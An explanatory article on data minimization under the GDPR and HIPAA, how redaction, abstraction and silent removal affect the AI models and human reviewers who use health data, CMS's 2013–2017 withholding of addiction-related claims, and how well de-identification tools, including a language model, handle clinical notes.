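# Data minimization and the context that AI models and human overseers need

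## What data minimization removes, and who needs it afterwards

Data minimization means limiting the personal data that an organization collects, shares or keeps to what a stated purpose requires. European Union law makes it a general duty, and American law imposes a version of it on health care. Engineers now also apply it to AI systems by stripping names from prompts to language models, cutting patient details out of research files and deleting logs of customers' questions. Minimization reduces the harm from leaks and theft, because a hospital cannot leak an address it never recorded and a stolen file is worth less without names.

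The same steps can also remove a fact that somebody needs later. A doctor treating a feverish patient needs to know whether the patient has been abroad, and so do a language model that advises the doctor and a reviewer who checks the advice a month later. The harm depends on which facts are removed and on whether the people who use the remaining data can tell that something is missing.

### The rule in European and American law

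The European rule is Article 5(1)(c) of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), better known as the General Data Protection Regulation or GDPR. It requires the personal data an organization processes to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. Because the data must be "adequate", the rule sets a lower limit as well as an upper one. The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), accordingly tells organizations to hold only the minimum their purpose needs, but adds that people have a right to have data about them completed if it is inadequate for the purpose.

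The clause measures everything against a purpose, so the purpose has to come first. Under Article 5(1)(b), an organization collects data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not reuse them in an incompatible way, with allowances for public archives, research and statistics. Ireland's regulator, the Data Protection Commission, explains in *Principles of Data Protection* that the organization should settle those purposes when it collects the data. Under Article 5(1)(e), it may keep data in a form that identifies people for no longer than the purposes require. Article 5(2) makes the organization responsible for demonstrating that it has complied, which assumes that somebody will check.

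On 21 October 2026, EU member states agreed a position on simplifying these rules, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they intend to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data. The EU institutions will negotiate next.

The American rule is part of the Privacy Rule under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996. It applies to "covered entities" (health plans, clearinghouses and most providers) and their "business associates" (outside firms that handle patient data for them). A vendor that runs an AI tool on a hospital's records is a business associate. Both groups must make "reasonable efforts to limit protected health information to the minimum necessary" for the intended purpose, according to the current wording as reprinted by the compliance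 publisher J. J. Keller. The official 2005 print at govinfo listed only covered entities.

*Minimum Necessary Requirement*, from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), lists exceptions to the standard. The standard does not apply when a provider requests or discloses information for treatment, so a treating doctor may see the whole record. Nor does it apply to disclosures that HHS requires to enforce the Privacy Rule. These exceptions cover one group that reasons from the data and one that oversees, but the second exception is narrow. The ordinary standard still applies to a hospital employee who reviews an AI tool's advice, because that person is neither treating the patient nor enforcing the Privacy Rule.

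*Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* (eCFR) requires the hospital to identify which classes of staff need access to patient information and which categories of information each class needs. The hospital may not use or disclose an entire medical record unless it can specifically justify doing so. If the hospital overlooks a reviewer's role when listing who needs information, the reviewer gets no access, even if nobody meant to prevent oversight.

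### Two routes to de-identification

Health information that no longer identifies anyone falls outside the Privacy Rule. HIPAA offers two ways to get there.

The Safe Harbor route consists of removing 18 types of identifier belonging to the patient or to relatives, employers and household members. Most are names, numbers and addresses of one kind or another: telephone and Social Security numbers, medical record numbers, e-mail and IP addresses, device serial numbers. Fingerprints, voiceprints and full-face photographs are on the list too. Two of the 18 types cut further into the meaning of a record:

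- **Places.** Everything smaller than a state must go, except the first three digits of a ZIP code where the area they cover has more than 20,000 people.
- **Dates.** Only the year may stay. HHS confirms in its guidance that this includes the dates of laboratory tests. Ages of 90 and over merge into one category.

The organization must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. In an example from HHS, removing the 18 identifiers would not be enough because the record still lists the patient's occupation as former president of the state university.

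The rules on dates and places are strict because these details can single people out when combined. HHS cites estimates that full date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code together single out more than half of US residents, compared with about 0.04% for year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code.

The other route is expert determination. A person with suitable statistical knowledge determines that the risk of identification by the anticipated recipient is "very small", and documents the analysis. HHS sets no numerical threshold. The expert can fit the removal to the use. For example, one file might carry detailed location codes with ages in five-year bands, and another might carry coarse locations with age in days, provided that nobody can join the two to identify a patient. The expert can weigh usefulness only when choosing among methods that meet the standard.

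HHS acknowledges that de-identification loses information and that both HIPAA routes leave some risk of re-identification. Neither route treats free text differently from database fields, and the software that searches clinical notes for identifiers makes errors. HIPAA also provides an intermediate form, the "limited data set", which drops names and most identifying numbers but keeps towns, ZIP codes and full dates. An organization may share it for research, public health or health care operations if the recipient signs an agreement not to identify or contact anyone in it. The agreement provides protection that would otherwise require deleting more data.

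### Seven operations on one sentence

The table shows what each common form of minimization does to this invented line from a patient record: "Maria Lopez, 34, came back from Ghana on 3 March and has had a fever since 9 March."

| Operation | Result | Who can reverse it | Visible mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction: deleting text or replacing it with a blank or label | "[NAME], 34, came back from [COUNTRY] on [DATE] and has had a fever since [DATE]." | Whoever kept the original | Yes, unless the editor deletes words without a label |
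| Abstraction: replacing a detail with a more general one | "A woman in her thirties came back from West Africa in early March and has since had a fever." | Whoever kept the original | No, though vague wording may be a hint |
| Pseudonymization: replacing an identifier with a consistent stand-in | "Patient 4471, 34, came back from Ghana on 3 March and has had a fever since 9 March." | Whoever holds the key | Yes for a code, no for an invented name |
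| Suppression: leaving out whole records or fields | No sentence. The file has 999 patients, or has all 1,000 and no travel field. | Whoever kept the original | Usually none |
| Summarizing: writing a shorter version | "Adult with fever since 9 March." | Whoever kept the original | No |
| Routing: choosing the recipient by sensitivity | Unchanged, but it goes to a small model inside the hospital and never reaches a larger one outside | Anyone with authority to resend it | None for the model that received nothing |
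| Deletion after a set time | Unchanged for 30 days, then gone | Nobody, once the backups have gone | None, unless a log records the deletion |

Legal de-identification combines several of these. Safe Harbor would strip the name and reduce both dates to the year. "34" could stay, and so could "Ghana", because the rule removes only locations smaller than a state. The reader would still learn that the patient had travelled, but not that the fever began six days after the return.

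Whether removed details can be restored depends mainly on what records someone keeps. In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) redact "New York" to a location label or abstract it to "a city in the U.S.". They keep a map of the replacements so that their software can restore the original words in the model's answer. The user reads a complete text, but the model reasoned without knowing which city it was.

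Pseudonymization is the operation that people most often design to be reversible. The GDPR's definition, which the EU Agency for Railways reproduces in ERA's *Pseudonymisation*, requires that the additional information needed to link data to a person stay separate and under protection. HIPAA likewise lets a covered entity attach a re-identification code to a de-identified record, as long as the code does not derive from facts about the patient and the entity does not disclose how to decode it. Anonymization goes further and makes data unlinkable to any individual, which takes them outside EU data protection law, as the EDPB's *Anonymisation / pseudonymisation* explains. (The EDPB is the European Data Protection Board, which issues guidance on the GDPR.)

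Under the EDPB's July 2026 draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), whether data is anonymous depends on what a given holder can realistically do to identify people. The same dataset can therefore be personal data for one party and anonymous for another, as the law firm Sidley notes in *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

### Marked and silent removal

The last column of the table matters as much as the third. A label such as [COUNTRY] shows the reader that a fact was removed and what kind it was, so the reader can ask for it or decline to answer. "Adult with fever since 9 March" has no sign that anything is missing, so it reads like a complete account of a patient who had not travelled.

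HHS illustrates the difference with a table of four imaginary patients aged 15, 21, 36 and 91. One version blacks out the riskiest values, including the first and last ages, which leaves visible gaps. Another uses perturbation, which replaces true values with equally specific false ones, so the ages become 16, 20, 34 and 93. All four ages are now wrong, but none looks wrong, and the average is still 40.75. HHS notes that practitioners perturb data to maintain properties such as the average, so a statistician loses little, but someone treating the 15-year-old would have the wrong age.

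There are arguments for not marking where details were removed. In *Operationalizing the Motivated Intruder*, Grötzner and Tippe argue that "destructive redaction" breaks up the text and makes language models perform worse. They prefer abstraction, which turns "Project Titan" into "a strategic internal initiative", and also describe substituting plausible fictional details. An intruder who cannot tell real details from invented ones has a harder time linking a prompt to a person or company, but an honest reader cannot tell them apart either. An organization that replaces facts without marking the changes should at least keep a record that it did so, where reviewers can reach it and intruders cannot.

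### Those who reason and those who oversee

Some people and systems reason from minimized data, such as a doctor choosing a test, a researcher estimating a rate, or a language model answering a question. Others use it to oversee that reasoning, including auditors, clinical reviewers and the staff who watch for misuse of an AI service.

For those who reason from the data, the main danger is giving a wrong answer confidently, with no sign that needed information was missing. Declining to answer would be safer, but that requires noticing the gap, which is hard when information is removed silently.

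The danger for overseers is blind oversight, in which they review a model's output but cannot detect the fault because an earlier step removed the evidence. For example, a model might read the summary "Adult with fever since 9 March" and advise against a malaria test. A reviewer who checks the advice against the same summary would find it reasonable and sign off on the error.

Either danger can occur without the other. If the model reads the full record and the reviewer sees only a redacted log, the advice may be excellent, but the reviewer cannot tell whether it is. If the model works from the summary and the reviewer has the full record, the model may make mistakes, but the reviewer can catch them. The second arrangement exposes the patient's details to one reviewer, perhaps for a small sample of cases, and keeps them from the model and its vendor. Who receives the data is therefore a separate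 decision from how much to remove.

### What no later step can restore

Information theory has an exact statement of the limit. Let X be the answer to a question (does this patient have malaria?), let Y be the full record, and let Z be the version left after minimization. If Z derives from Y and from nothing else that bears on X, the three form a chain, X → Y → Z, and the data processing inequality holds:

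I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

The mutual information I(X; Y) measures, in bits, how much knowing the record Y reduces uncertainty about X. It equals H(X) − H(X | Y), the uncertainty before seeing the record minus the average uncertainty after. If a model computes an answer W from the minimized record Z alone, then I(X; W) ≤ I(X; Z). No later step can restore information about X that an earlier step removed, so neither a larger model nor a more careful reviewer can recover it from Z alone.

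The bound applies only while the chain is closed. A model that asks the patient about travel, or a reviewer who retrieves the original record, brings in new information. General medical knowledge helps a model make better use of Z, but the bound still applies because that knowledge contains nothing about this particular patient.

The two sides of the inequality can also be equal, so privacy and accuracy do not always conflict. If a name adds no information about malaria to the rest of the record, deleting it loses nothing relevant to malaria. The inequality concerns the information present in a text, which may be more than a reader can use, so a tired doctor may well do better with one accurate page than with four hundred.

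### A worked example

Suppose that 1,000 patients arrive at a hospital with a fever. Fifty of them have travelled to a region with malaria, and 10 of those 50 are the only patients who have the disease. The hospital tests any patient whose risk of malaria is at least 5%, and the test is always accurate.

When the hospital can see who travelled, it can put the risk at 10 in 50, or 20%, for the travellers and zero for the rest. It tests the 50 travellers and finds all 10 cases.

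If the travel field is removed from every record, the hospital can no longer tell the patients apart, and each has a risk of 10 in 1,000, or 1%. That is below the threshold, so the hospital tests nobody and misses all 10.

Before anyone looks at a record, the uncertainty about whether a given patient has malaria is 0.081 bits. Travel history removes 0.045 of those bits on average, a little over half. Without it, the record removes none. The hospital could still find every case by lowering its testing threshold to 1%, but it would then have to take blood samples from all 1,000 patients, 950 more than before.

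The model predicts 10 cases among 1,000 patients, and 10 occur, so its 1% figure is correct on average. An overseer who compares only these totals will find no error. To find the fault, the overseer would have to compare travellers with other patients, but the field that identifies travellers has been removed.

The hospital could have abstracted the records without losing anything needed for this question, by deleting the name, the country and both dates and keeping only a yes-or-no field for recent travel to a malarial region. Even a crude redaction might have saved the patients. If "came back from Ghana" becomes "came back from [COUNTRY]", the phrase still appears in 50 records and in none of the other 950, so a reader can pick out the travellers. The label still reveals that these patients travelled, which is both private and medically useful.

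### Necessary for which purpose

Whether travel history was "necessary" in this example depends on what the hospital wants to do. If it wants to forecast how many malaria cases to expect among its next 1,000 feverish patients, it needs only the 1% figure. To decide whom to test, it needs the travel field. To check whether its testing rule misses cases, it also needs later diagnoses, including those of patients it never tested.

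Zhou and colleagues point out that the importance of a detail depends on the task and on the capability of the model that receives it, so one list of removable details will not suit every system. Grötzner and Tippe found that strong privacy and a useful answer are incompatible in technical work where the answer depends on an exact identifier, such as a company's proprietary error code.

Oversight is easy to leave out of such judgments because necessity is usually judged by the immediate result. Zhou and colleagues define the best version of a prompt as the one that reveals least while the model's answer still passes a quality check. That definition is sensible for protecting a user's prompt, but an organization that applied the same test to its records would discard everything the answer did not need, including whatever a reviewer would need to find out why an answer was wrong. Article 5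 does not require this. An organization can name review as one of its purposes when it collects the data, and then ask what the review requires. It must still justify the amount of data, and keeping an extra copy increases the risk of theft.

A summary by the EDPB (2025) describes a hospital research scheme in which research groups work with pseudonymized data inside a secure system, and a separate trust centre holds the means to match the pseudonyms to patients. If a quality check needs the raw data, or if patients need to hear about a risk, the trust centre reverses the pseudonymization and the hospital that supplied the data contacts the patients, without the researchers ever learning who they are.

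## Addiction-related claims removed from US health research files

Between late 2013 and mid-2017, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) withheld every insurance claim that carried a code for addiction from the US government's main health research files. CMS runs Medicare, the federal insurance program for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities, and oversees Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes. Researchers use the bills that hospitals and doctors send to these programs to study disease rates, treatment costs and hospital performance.

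CMS withheld the claims to protect patients. It did not announce the change, and nothing in the files marked where the claims had been.

### Why addiction records had special protection

CMS was applying Part 2 of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a confidentiality rule that dates from 1975. At the time, many people with addictions avoided treatment because they feared exposure. *Confidentiality protections versus collaborative care in the treatment of substance use disorders* quotes the members of Congress behind the underlying law, who warned that fear of "records that will attach for life" would keep thousands away from treatment.

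Patients had good reason to fear disclosure. The Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), the part of HHS that wrote the later versions of the rule, says in *Confidentiality of Substance Use Disorder Patient Records* (2017) that disclosure can lead patients to lose their jobs, their homes, custody of their children, fair treatment by doctors and insurers, and in some cases their liberty. Part 2 aims to ensure that having treatment records doesn't make people more vulnerable than those who don't seek treatment. That protection also helps research, because people who stay away from clinics never appear in a claims file.

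Part 2 is stricter than HIPAA. A treatment program generally needs a patient's written consent before sending records even to another doctor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy Protections for Individuals with Substance Use Disorders*.

### How a research exception left out CMS

The law behind Part 2 allows disclosure to qualified researchers without the patient's consent. But a 1987 revision of the rule, whose wording was still in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), made this depend on whether "the program director makes a determination" that the researcher qualifies. A "program" meant someone who provides addiction treatment. CMS pays for treatment but doesn't provide it, so it had no program director to approve requests.

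Nicholas Bagley, a legal scholar writing on the health-policy blog The Incidental Economist, at first thought SAMHSA had misread its own rule, but he was less sure after studying the definitions. He suggested the drafters had overlooked insurers because nobody could analyze huge sets of claims when the rule was first written.

CMS had released the claims for years under the same wording. Frakt's *CMS's statement about data withholding* reproduces the agency's explanation for the change. CMS had seen no need to redact the research files because they had never contained names, addresses or Social Security numbers. Then researchers began asking for identifiable data that they could link to other sources, and more outside datasets became available that might help someone re-identify a patient. In 2013 SAMHSA advised CMS to stop releasing research files with addiction treatment information unless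 patients consented.

CMS added that the information was still available in its limited data sets and public files. Frakt replied that colleagues could not get addiction-related claims even in de-identified form. Bagley objected mainly to how the agencies handled the change. He knew of no apparent breach during the years when the claims were released, and he thought SAMHSA could have accommodated CMS temporarily while amending the rule.

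### One code removes a whole claim

A claim is a bill for a hospital stay or other service, and it can list several diagnoses. Suppose a hospital admits a woman with liver disease caused by hepatitis C, and her doctor also records opioid dependence. CMS's filter would have removed the entire bill because of the opioid code, including the hepatitis C diagnosis and the length and cost of the stay.

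The filter also removed claims that Part 2 may never have covered. Part 2 applies to specialized treatment programs and units, and usually not to emergency rooms or general wards, but CMS selected claims by their codes, regardless of who had submitted them. One commenter on SAMHSA's later proposal complained of the same problem in the monthly claims data that CMS sends to groups of health care providers.

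Researchers had to find out for themselves how much had been removed. The Incidental Economist's *How much Medicare data are being withheld anyway?* found that codes on CMS's list appeared on about 5% of inpatient claims, 1% of claims from outpatient institutions and 0.5% of claims from physicians in the complete 2011 Medicare files, but on almost none in the 2012 files. A second research group, at another institution, found much the same. None of the senior investigators the blog contacted had known of the deletion when they received their data.

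The inpatient share later proved higher. Bagley and Frakt's *In NEJM* cites 6.43% of Medicare inpatient claims for 2013 and 6.8% for 2014, and about 8% for Medicaid.

### What the Medicaid files lost

Kathryn Rough and her colleagues at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston measured the effect on other diagnoses in a research letter in *JAMA* in March 2016. They used 63 million inpatient and 13.6 billion outpatient Medicaid claims, as The Hospitalist's *Privacy measure inadvertently suppresses substance abuse data* reports. Their files for 2000–2006 still had the addiction-related claims, and their files for 2007–2010 did not. (CMS adopted the policy only in 2013, but the redacted files included records of earlier care.)

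The group chose six conditions that often accompany addiction and four that have no close link to it: type 2 diabetes, stroke, hypertension and kidney disease. It then applied segmented regression, which fits one trend line to the rates before a break and another to the rates after it. In its usual form the model is:

rate(t) = a + b·t + c·D(t) + d·D(t)·(t − T)

Here T is the time of the break, and D(t) is 0 before it and 1 afterwards. The coefficient c measures the jump at the break, and d measures any change in the slope. If a disease was already becoming rarer, that trend would show up in b and would not be counted as an effect of the redaction.

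| Condition | Fall in inpatient diagnosis rate |
|---|---|
| Hepatitis C | 56.7% |
| Tobacco use | 51.3% |
| Cirrhosis | 48.9% |
| Depression | 38.4% |
| Anxiety | 26.6% |
| HIV | 24.0% |

The figures for the four comparison conditions barely changed. This is good evidence against most other explanations, because a change in who enrolled in Medicaid or in how hospitals filled in their bills would probably have affected diabetes and hypertension too.

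Outpatient rates fell much less, and only the 6.3% drop for anxiety was statistically significant. In Medicare, CMS removed a far smaller share of outpatient claims than of inpatient claims, which may explain the difference. A patient with a chronic illness also tends to make many outpatient visits, and a doctor treating hepatitis C may have no reason to record an addiction at each one.

Bagley's *If you care about research, you should care about federal data suppression* gives raw HIV diagnosis rates of 2,076 per 100,000 Medicaid beneficiaries in 2006 and 1,254 in 2007. That is a fall of 40%, compared with 24% in the regression. The regression estimate is probably the better guide because it uses the trend over all the years rather than just two.

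### The same Medicare claims with and without redaction

A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out some other change in the same year that affected only the six conditions. Austin, Bynum and colleagues avoided this problem in *Long-Term Implications Of A Short-Term Policy* (2018) by applying CMS's redaction to complete Medicare claims for 2012 and comparing the results with those from the unredacted claims. Both sets covered the same patients and year, so any difference came from the redaction.

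According to Murtha's (2018) account of the study, *Medicare Substance Abuse Data Redacted for 4 Years, Fueling Flawed Research*, 7.1% of the 6.3 million beneficiaries had at least one claim removed. The redacted data underestimated the prevalence of hepatitis C by 11.7%, and by more among people under 65. They also underestimated inpatient admissions and spending by about 5% each, an error of $6.8 billion in spending.

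The hepatitis C figure is much smaller than the 56.7% in the Medicaid study, but they measure different things. Rough's group counted diagnoses on hospital bills, whereas prevalence is a count of patients, and a patient is missed only if no remaining claim shows the disease. Researchers who could combine inpatient and outpatient claims were therefore less likely to miss patients than those who used hospital bills alone.

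Roberto, Brandt and colleagues (2017) detected missing claims among Medicare beneficiaries with serious mental illness by comparing the sum of each person's 2012 claims with an unredacted total of that person's spending. The two figures differed for 19.7% of the group. The comparison identified people whose records were incomplete without revealing their diagnoses.

### Data missing not at random

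Statisticians classify missing data by its cause. If a computer fault deletes every hundredth claim, the claims are *missing completely at random*, and the rest are still a fair sample. If a hospital loses more records of older patients but still has everyone's age on file, the records may be *missing at random*. This confusing term means that the remaining information explains the pattern of missing records. An analyst can then give the surviving records of older patients more weight.

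The addiction-related claims were *missing not at random*: whether a claim was missing depended on the very value that the researcher could no longer see. Write S = 1 for a claim with an addiction code and R = 1 for a claim that remains in the file. Then:

P(R = 1 | S = 1) = 0 and P(R = 1 | S = 0) = 1

Reweighting cannot correct this bias without outside information, because the file has no claims with S = 1 left to weight. A file ten times as large would have the same bias, and its narrower margins of error would make the wrong answer look more certain.

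The bias also differs from place to place. Rough and her colleagues gave the example of a hospital that regularly admits patients with addictions. Its readmission rate, a common measure of quality, will look artificially low.

In a hypothetical example, two hospitals each discharge 1,000 patients. At both, 30% of patients with an addiction are readmitted within a month, compared with 10% of other patients. Hospital A has 400 patients with addictions and Hospital B has 50, so the true readmission rates are 18% at A and 11% at B.

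Now suppose doctors record the addiction only on the second stay. CMS deletes the claims for those second stays but keeps the claims for the first. Hospital A appears to have 60 readmissions among 1,000 patients, or 6%, and Hospital B appears to have 95, or 9.5%. Hospital A looks better even though it actually had more readmissions. If doctors record the addiction on both stays, both hospitals appear to have a readmission rate of 10%.

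Studies that aren't about addiction can produce wrong results in the same way. A researcher who compares two heart drugs has to allow for patients' other illnesses, including addiction. If doctors prescribe one of the drugs more often to patients with addictions, the redacted file will hide part of the reason that patients taking that drug fare worse.

### Masking the code or controlling access

CMS could have deleted only the addiction code from each claim. The files would then have kept the hepatitis C diagnosis, the hospital stay and the $6.8 billion, and they would have shown the true readmission rates for both hospitals in the example. Researchers still could not have studied addiction or adjusted for it.

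Masking also protects patients less well than deletion. A bill from a methadone clinic suggests an addiction even without the code, and the Congressional Research Service notes that Part 2 restricts information about a record's source if it would reveal the patient's addiction. CMS would therefore have had to mask some providers' names too. Masking also costs more than deletion. SAMHSA developed a tool, Consent2Share, that removes individual items from a record according to the patient's consent, but some regional record-exchange networks left out all Part 2 data because separating it was difficult and expensive.

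If an agency masks only addiction codes, replacing a code with a label that reads "code removed" reveals the addiction, so CMS could not safely have labeled each removal. Similarly, under Part 2, a reply to an improper request for a patient's records may explain that the rule restricts addiction records in general, but may not confirm that it restricts that patient's. CMS could have attached a notice to the whole file stating how many claims it had withheld, by year and type of care. This would have warned researchers without exposing any patient.

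Controlled access keeps the data whole but limits who can use it and how. SAMHSA took this approach in its 2017 rule. Any "lawful holder" of the records, including CMS, may now disclose them to researchers who meet federal requirements for privacy or for the protection of human subjects. Researchers may also link the records to other datasets once an ethics board approves. Because linking requires identifiers, SAMHSA rejected a suggestion to withhold Social Security numbers.

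Many researchers supported the change and cited Rough's results. Other commenters warned that wider sharing would increase the risk of breaches, and that most holders of the data lacked the resources to check whether a researcher's purpose was genuine. SAMHSA answered that ethics review and the existing rules for researchers were adequate. The concern about breaches still has some force, because deleting the claims protects those patients if a research file is stolen.

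### Restoration and the present rule

SAMHSA published the rule in January 2017, and a White House review delayed its start to 21 March, according to Psychiatric News' *Rule Governing Confidentiality of Substance Use Data Updated*. CMS stopped redacting claims in mid-2017 and began restoring the missing ones. Ellen Meara, a co-author of the Medicare study, told Murtha that returning to the restored data was costly for researchers, and that the greatest loss was the studies nobody did while the opioid epidemic was growing.

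Part 2 still allows this research access. The eCFR's *Confidentiality of Substance Use Disorder Patient Records*, as of June 2026, requires researchers to publish only de-identified, aggregate results and to resist court demands for the records unless the rule permits access. It also bars anyone who obtains the records from using them against the patient in criminal, civil, administrative or legislative proceedings, unless the patient consents or a court authorizes it. These provisions address several of the harms that led Congress to protect the records, without removing any data.

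Meanwhile, researchers have gained faster access to CMS data. In April 2026, ResDAC, which helps them obtain the agency's files, announced that they could request monthly data updates for studies in CMS's Virtual Research Data Center.

The rule allows disclosure for research but does not require it, so other holders of claims can keep redacting them. The *2021 Data Use Guide* to a federal dataset on private health plans describes versions without addiction-related claims for certain entities, so users at least know that the claims are missing. In 2018 Murtha reported that insurers were still redacting the datasets they released themselves, and that researchers typically did not know how the data had been redacted.

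## Clinical notes with patient identifiers removed

Hospitals record much of their information about patients in free text, such as referral letters, nurses' notes and discharge summaries. Researchers use these notes to study disease and to train AI models. Before a hospital shares them, it usually has to remove whatever identifies the patient, including the 18 types of identifier on HIPAA's list.

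CMS could find addiction-related claims by their billing codes. Clinical notes have no such codes, so software has to decide whether each word identifies the patient. It can miss a patient's name or delete a diagnosis that looks like a name.

### How a tool decides what to remove

A de-identification tool splits a note into tokens, which are words, numbers and punctuation marks. It classifies each token as ordinary text or a type of identifier, such as a name or a date, then replaces the identifiers with blanks, labels or invented substitutes. Older tools rely on dictionaries of names and on patterns for dates and telephone numbers. Others use neural networks trained on hand-labeled notes. More recently, researchers have used large language models to rewrite the whole note with the identifiers replaced.

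Two measures describe how well a tool does this:

recall = identifiers removed ÷ all identifiers in the notes

precision = identifiers removed ÷ everything removed

A recall of 95% means the tool leaves one identifier in 20 in the notes. A precision of 75% means a quarter of what the tool removed did not identify anyone. Those wrong removals are false positives, and a tool that makes many of them is over-redacting.

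Many tools estimate how likely each token is to be an identifier and remove those above a threshold. In the invented note "Mr Graves seen 4/5. Grip strength 4/5. Graves' disease, on carbimazole," the first "4/5" is a date and the second is a test score. The estimates below are also invented.

| Token | Identifier? | Tool's estimate | Removed at a 50% threshold | Removed at a 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
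| Graves (the patient) | Yes | 97% | Yes | Yes |
| 4/5 (the date) | Yes | 45% | No | Yes |
| 4/5 (grip strength) | No | 30% | No | Yes |
| Graves' (the disease) | No | 20% | No | Yes |
| carbimazole | No | 2% | No | No |

At the 50% threshold, precision is 100% but recall is 50%, because the date stays in. At 10%, recall rises to 100% and precision drops to 50%. The note now reads "Mr [NAME] seen [DATE]. Grip strength [DATE]. [NAME] disease, on carbimazole." It no longer identifies Mr Graves, but it also lacks his diagnosis and his only test result.

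Developers generally favor recall, since a missed name can expose a patient. Researchers working with Swedish hospital records in 2020 measured the tradeoff by tuning one tool in five ways. Recall rose from 92.8% at the most balanced setting to 99.9% at the most cautious, while precision fell from 96.1% to 12.7%. The share of clinical terms affected rose from about 1% to about a third. At all five settings, the tool misclassified Sjögren syndrome, von Willebrand disease and Graves' disease as surnames.

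Other mistakes are harder to predict. Vakili and Dalianis, in *Utility Preservation of Clinical Text After De-Identification*, describe a tool that labeled the tibia, a bone in the lower leg, as a location. Experts who read its output also found that it had labeled TBC, short for tuberculosis, as an organization. A reader can guess the mistake from "fracture of the [LOCATION]", but less easily if the tool has replaced "tibia" with the name of a real town.

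Replacing names with invented ones also hides the real names that a tool misses. The surname Modig, for example, stands out in a note full of [NAME] labels, but not among invented names. The clinical experts whom Vakili and Dalianis consulted in Stockholm still strongly preferred labels, because labels let them see what the tool had done.

### What physicians found among the wrong removals

Precision gives every wrong removal the same weight, whether the lost word is "the" or the name of a drug. In *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025) therefore asked physicians to look at what the tools had removed by mistake.

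The team, based mainly at the University of Alberta, used 204 letters referring patients to rheumatologists and 2,000 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a public database of American intensive-care records. A computer scientist and a physician removed the identifiers from the letters by hand, and the team replaced them with invented ones. The MIMIC summaries already had placeholders instead of identifiers, and the team replaced those with invented identifiers too. The researchers therefore knew where nearly every identifier was and could count each tool's mistakes.

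They compared several kinds of tool. They prompted Llama 3.3, a general-purpose language model, with instructions and one example, after testing several prompts and choosing the one with the highest recall. ClinicalBERT is a smaller model trained on medical notes, Deidentify combines a neural network with fixed patterns, and Presidio is Microsoft's open-source tool for finding personal data. They also adapted some of the tools to Canadian addresses and health numbers, and ran ClinicalBERT and Presidio together.

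For three tools on each dataset, the team drew a random sample of 500 wrongly removed tokens. A computer scientist and a physician decided whether each removal had changed clinical information, such as a dose or the word "stop" in "stop smoking". Physicians then rated each of these changes as high severity if it might affect diagnosis or treatment, and low otherwise.

| Notes and tool | Recall | Precision | Tokens wrongly removed | Clinically relevant, of 500 | High severity, of 500 |
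|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters: Llama 3.3 | 99% | 75% | 2,404 | 89 | 67 |
| Letters: Deidentify (adapted) | 84% | 25% | 18,485 | 22 | 15 |
| Letters: ClinicalBERT with Presidio | 96% | 19% | 29,609 | 14 | 10 |
| MIMIC-III: Llama 3.3 | 94% | 73% | 50,158 | 252 | 195 |
| MIMIC-III: Deidentify | 83% | 79% | 31,381 | 444 | 387 |
| MIMIC-III: ClinicalBERT | 95% | 89% | 16,532 | 263 | 218 |

The paper states that 70–80% of false positives caused changes that doctors considered severe, but by its own counts, this share applies only to the clinically relevant removals. On the letters, 67 of Llama's wrong removals were of high severity, which is 75% of the 89 clinically relevant ones and 13% of all 500 in the sample. Deidentify did much worse on the MIMIC summaries, where 387 of the 500 were of high severity, or 77%.

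Llama looks like the most harmful tool on the letters if one compares only the samples of 500. But it made far fewer wrong removals in total. An estimate of the clinically relevant losses has to combine the two figures:

2,404 × 89/500 ≈ 428

That is about two losses per letter. The same calculation gives about 813 for Deidentify and 829 for ClinicalBERT with Presidio, or four per letter. These two estimates are rough because they rest on only 22 and 14 relevant cases. The counts are of tokens, so a lost three-word phrase counts three times.

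Llama also missed the fewest identifiers in the letters, at 66 tokens compared with 1,163 for Deidentify. It therefore seems to have protected patients better while removing less of their medical history. Lowering a tool's threshold raises its recall but reduces its precision, while a more capable tool can improve both.

On the MIMIC summaries, the same calculation gives about four relevant losses per summary for ClinicalBERT, 13 for Llama and 14 for Deidentify. The summaries are about twice as long as the letters, which explains part of the difference between the two sets of documents. ClinicalBERT may have had an unfair advantage here, because its developers trained it on MIMIC notes.

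Precision also depends on what counts as an identifier. The team had decided to leave the details of doctors and clinics in the letters, but many tools remove all names. About two-thirds of the sampled "mistakes" by Deidentify and by ClinicalBERT with Presidio were doctor or clinic details. When the team rescored 100 letters and counted these details as identifiers, the precision of ClinicalBERT with Presidio rose from 19% to 47%. Llama, which had been prompted to keep provider details, had a recall of only 81% under the new definition.

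Accuracy, the share of all tokens that a tool handles correctly, is less informative than either measure. Fewer than one token in 20 in the letters was an identifier, so a tool that removed nothing would have been more than 95% accurate.

### A score for what survives

Physicians cannot review every note, so researchers have looked for an automatic measure of *clinical information retention*, meaning how much of a note's medical content remains after de-identification. An earlier measure used software to predict diagnosis codes from a note before and after redaction, then compared the two lists. Deleting a test result or a detail of the patient's history usually doesn't change the codes, so the measure misses the loss. On the letters, its scores correlated negatively (−0.34) with human judgments of how much information remained.

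Aghakasiri and colleagues proposed a replacement called CIRE, for Clinical Information Retention Evaluation:

1. Software aligns the original note with the de-identified version.
2. It cuts both into matching chunks of 20 tokens.
3. A language model compares each pair of chunks and answers yes or no to whether the removal changed any clinically meaningful information.
4. The note's score is the share of chunks with no such change.

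CIRE scores correlated strongly with human judgments on the letters (0.78) but only moderately on the MIMIC summaries (0.40). By this measure, ClinicalBERT with Presidio retained 95% of the clinical information in the letters, Llama 93% and Deidentify 90%.

The average letter has 755 tokens, which make about 38 chunks, so a score of 95% means roughly two damaged chunks per letter. The score also gives each damaged chunk the same weight, so a letter that has lost the dose of a dangerous drug can score the same as one that has lost a minor detail of family history.

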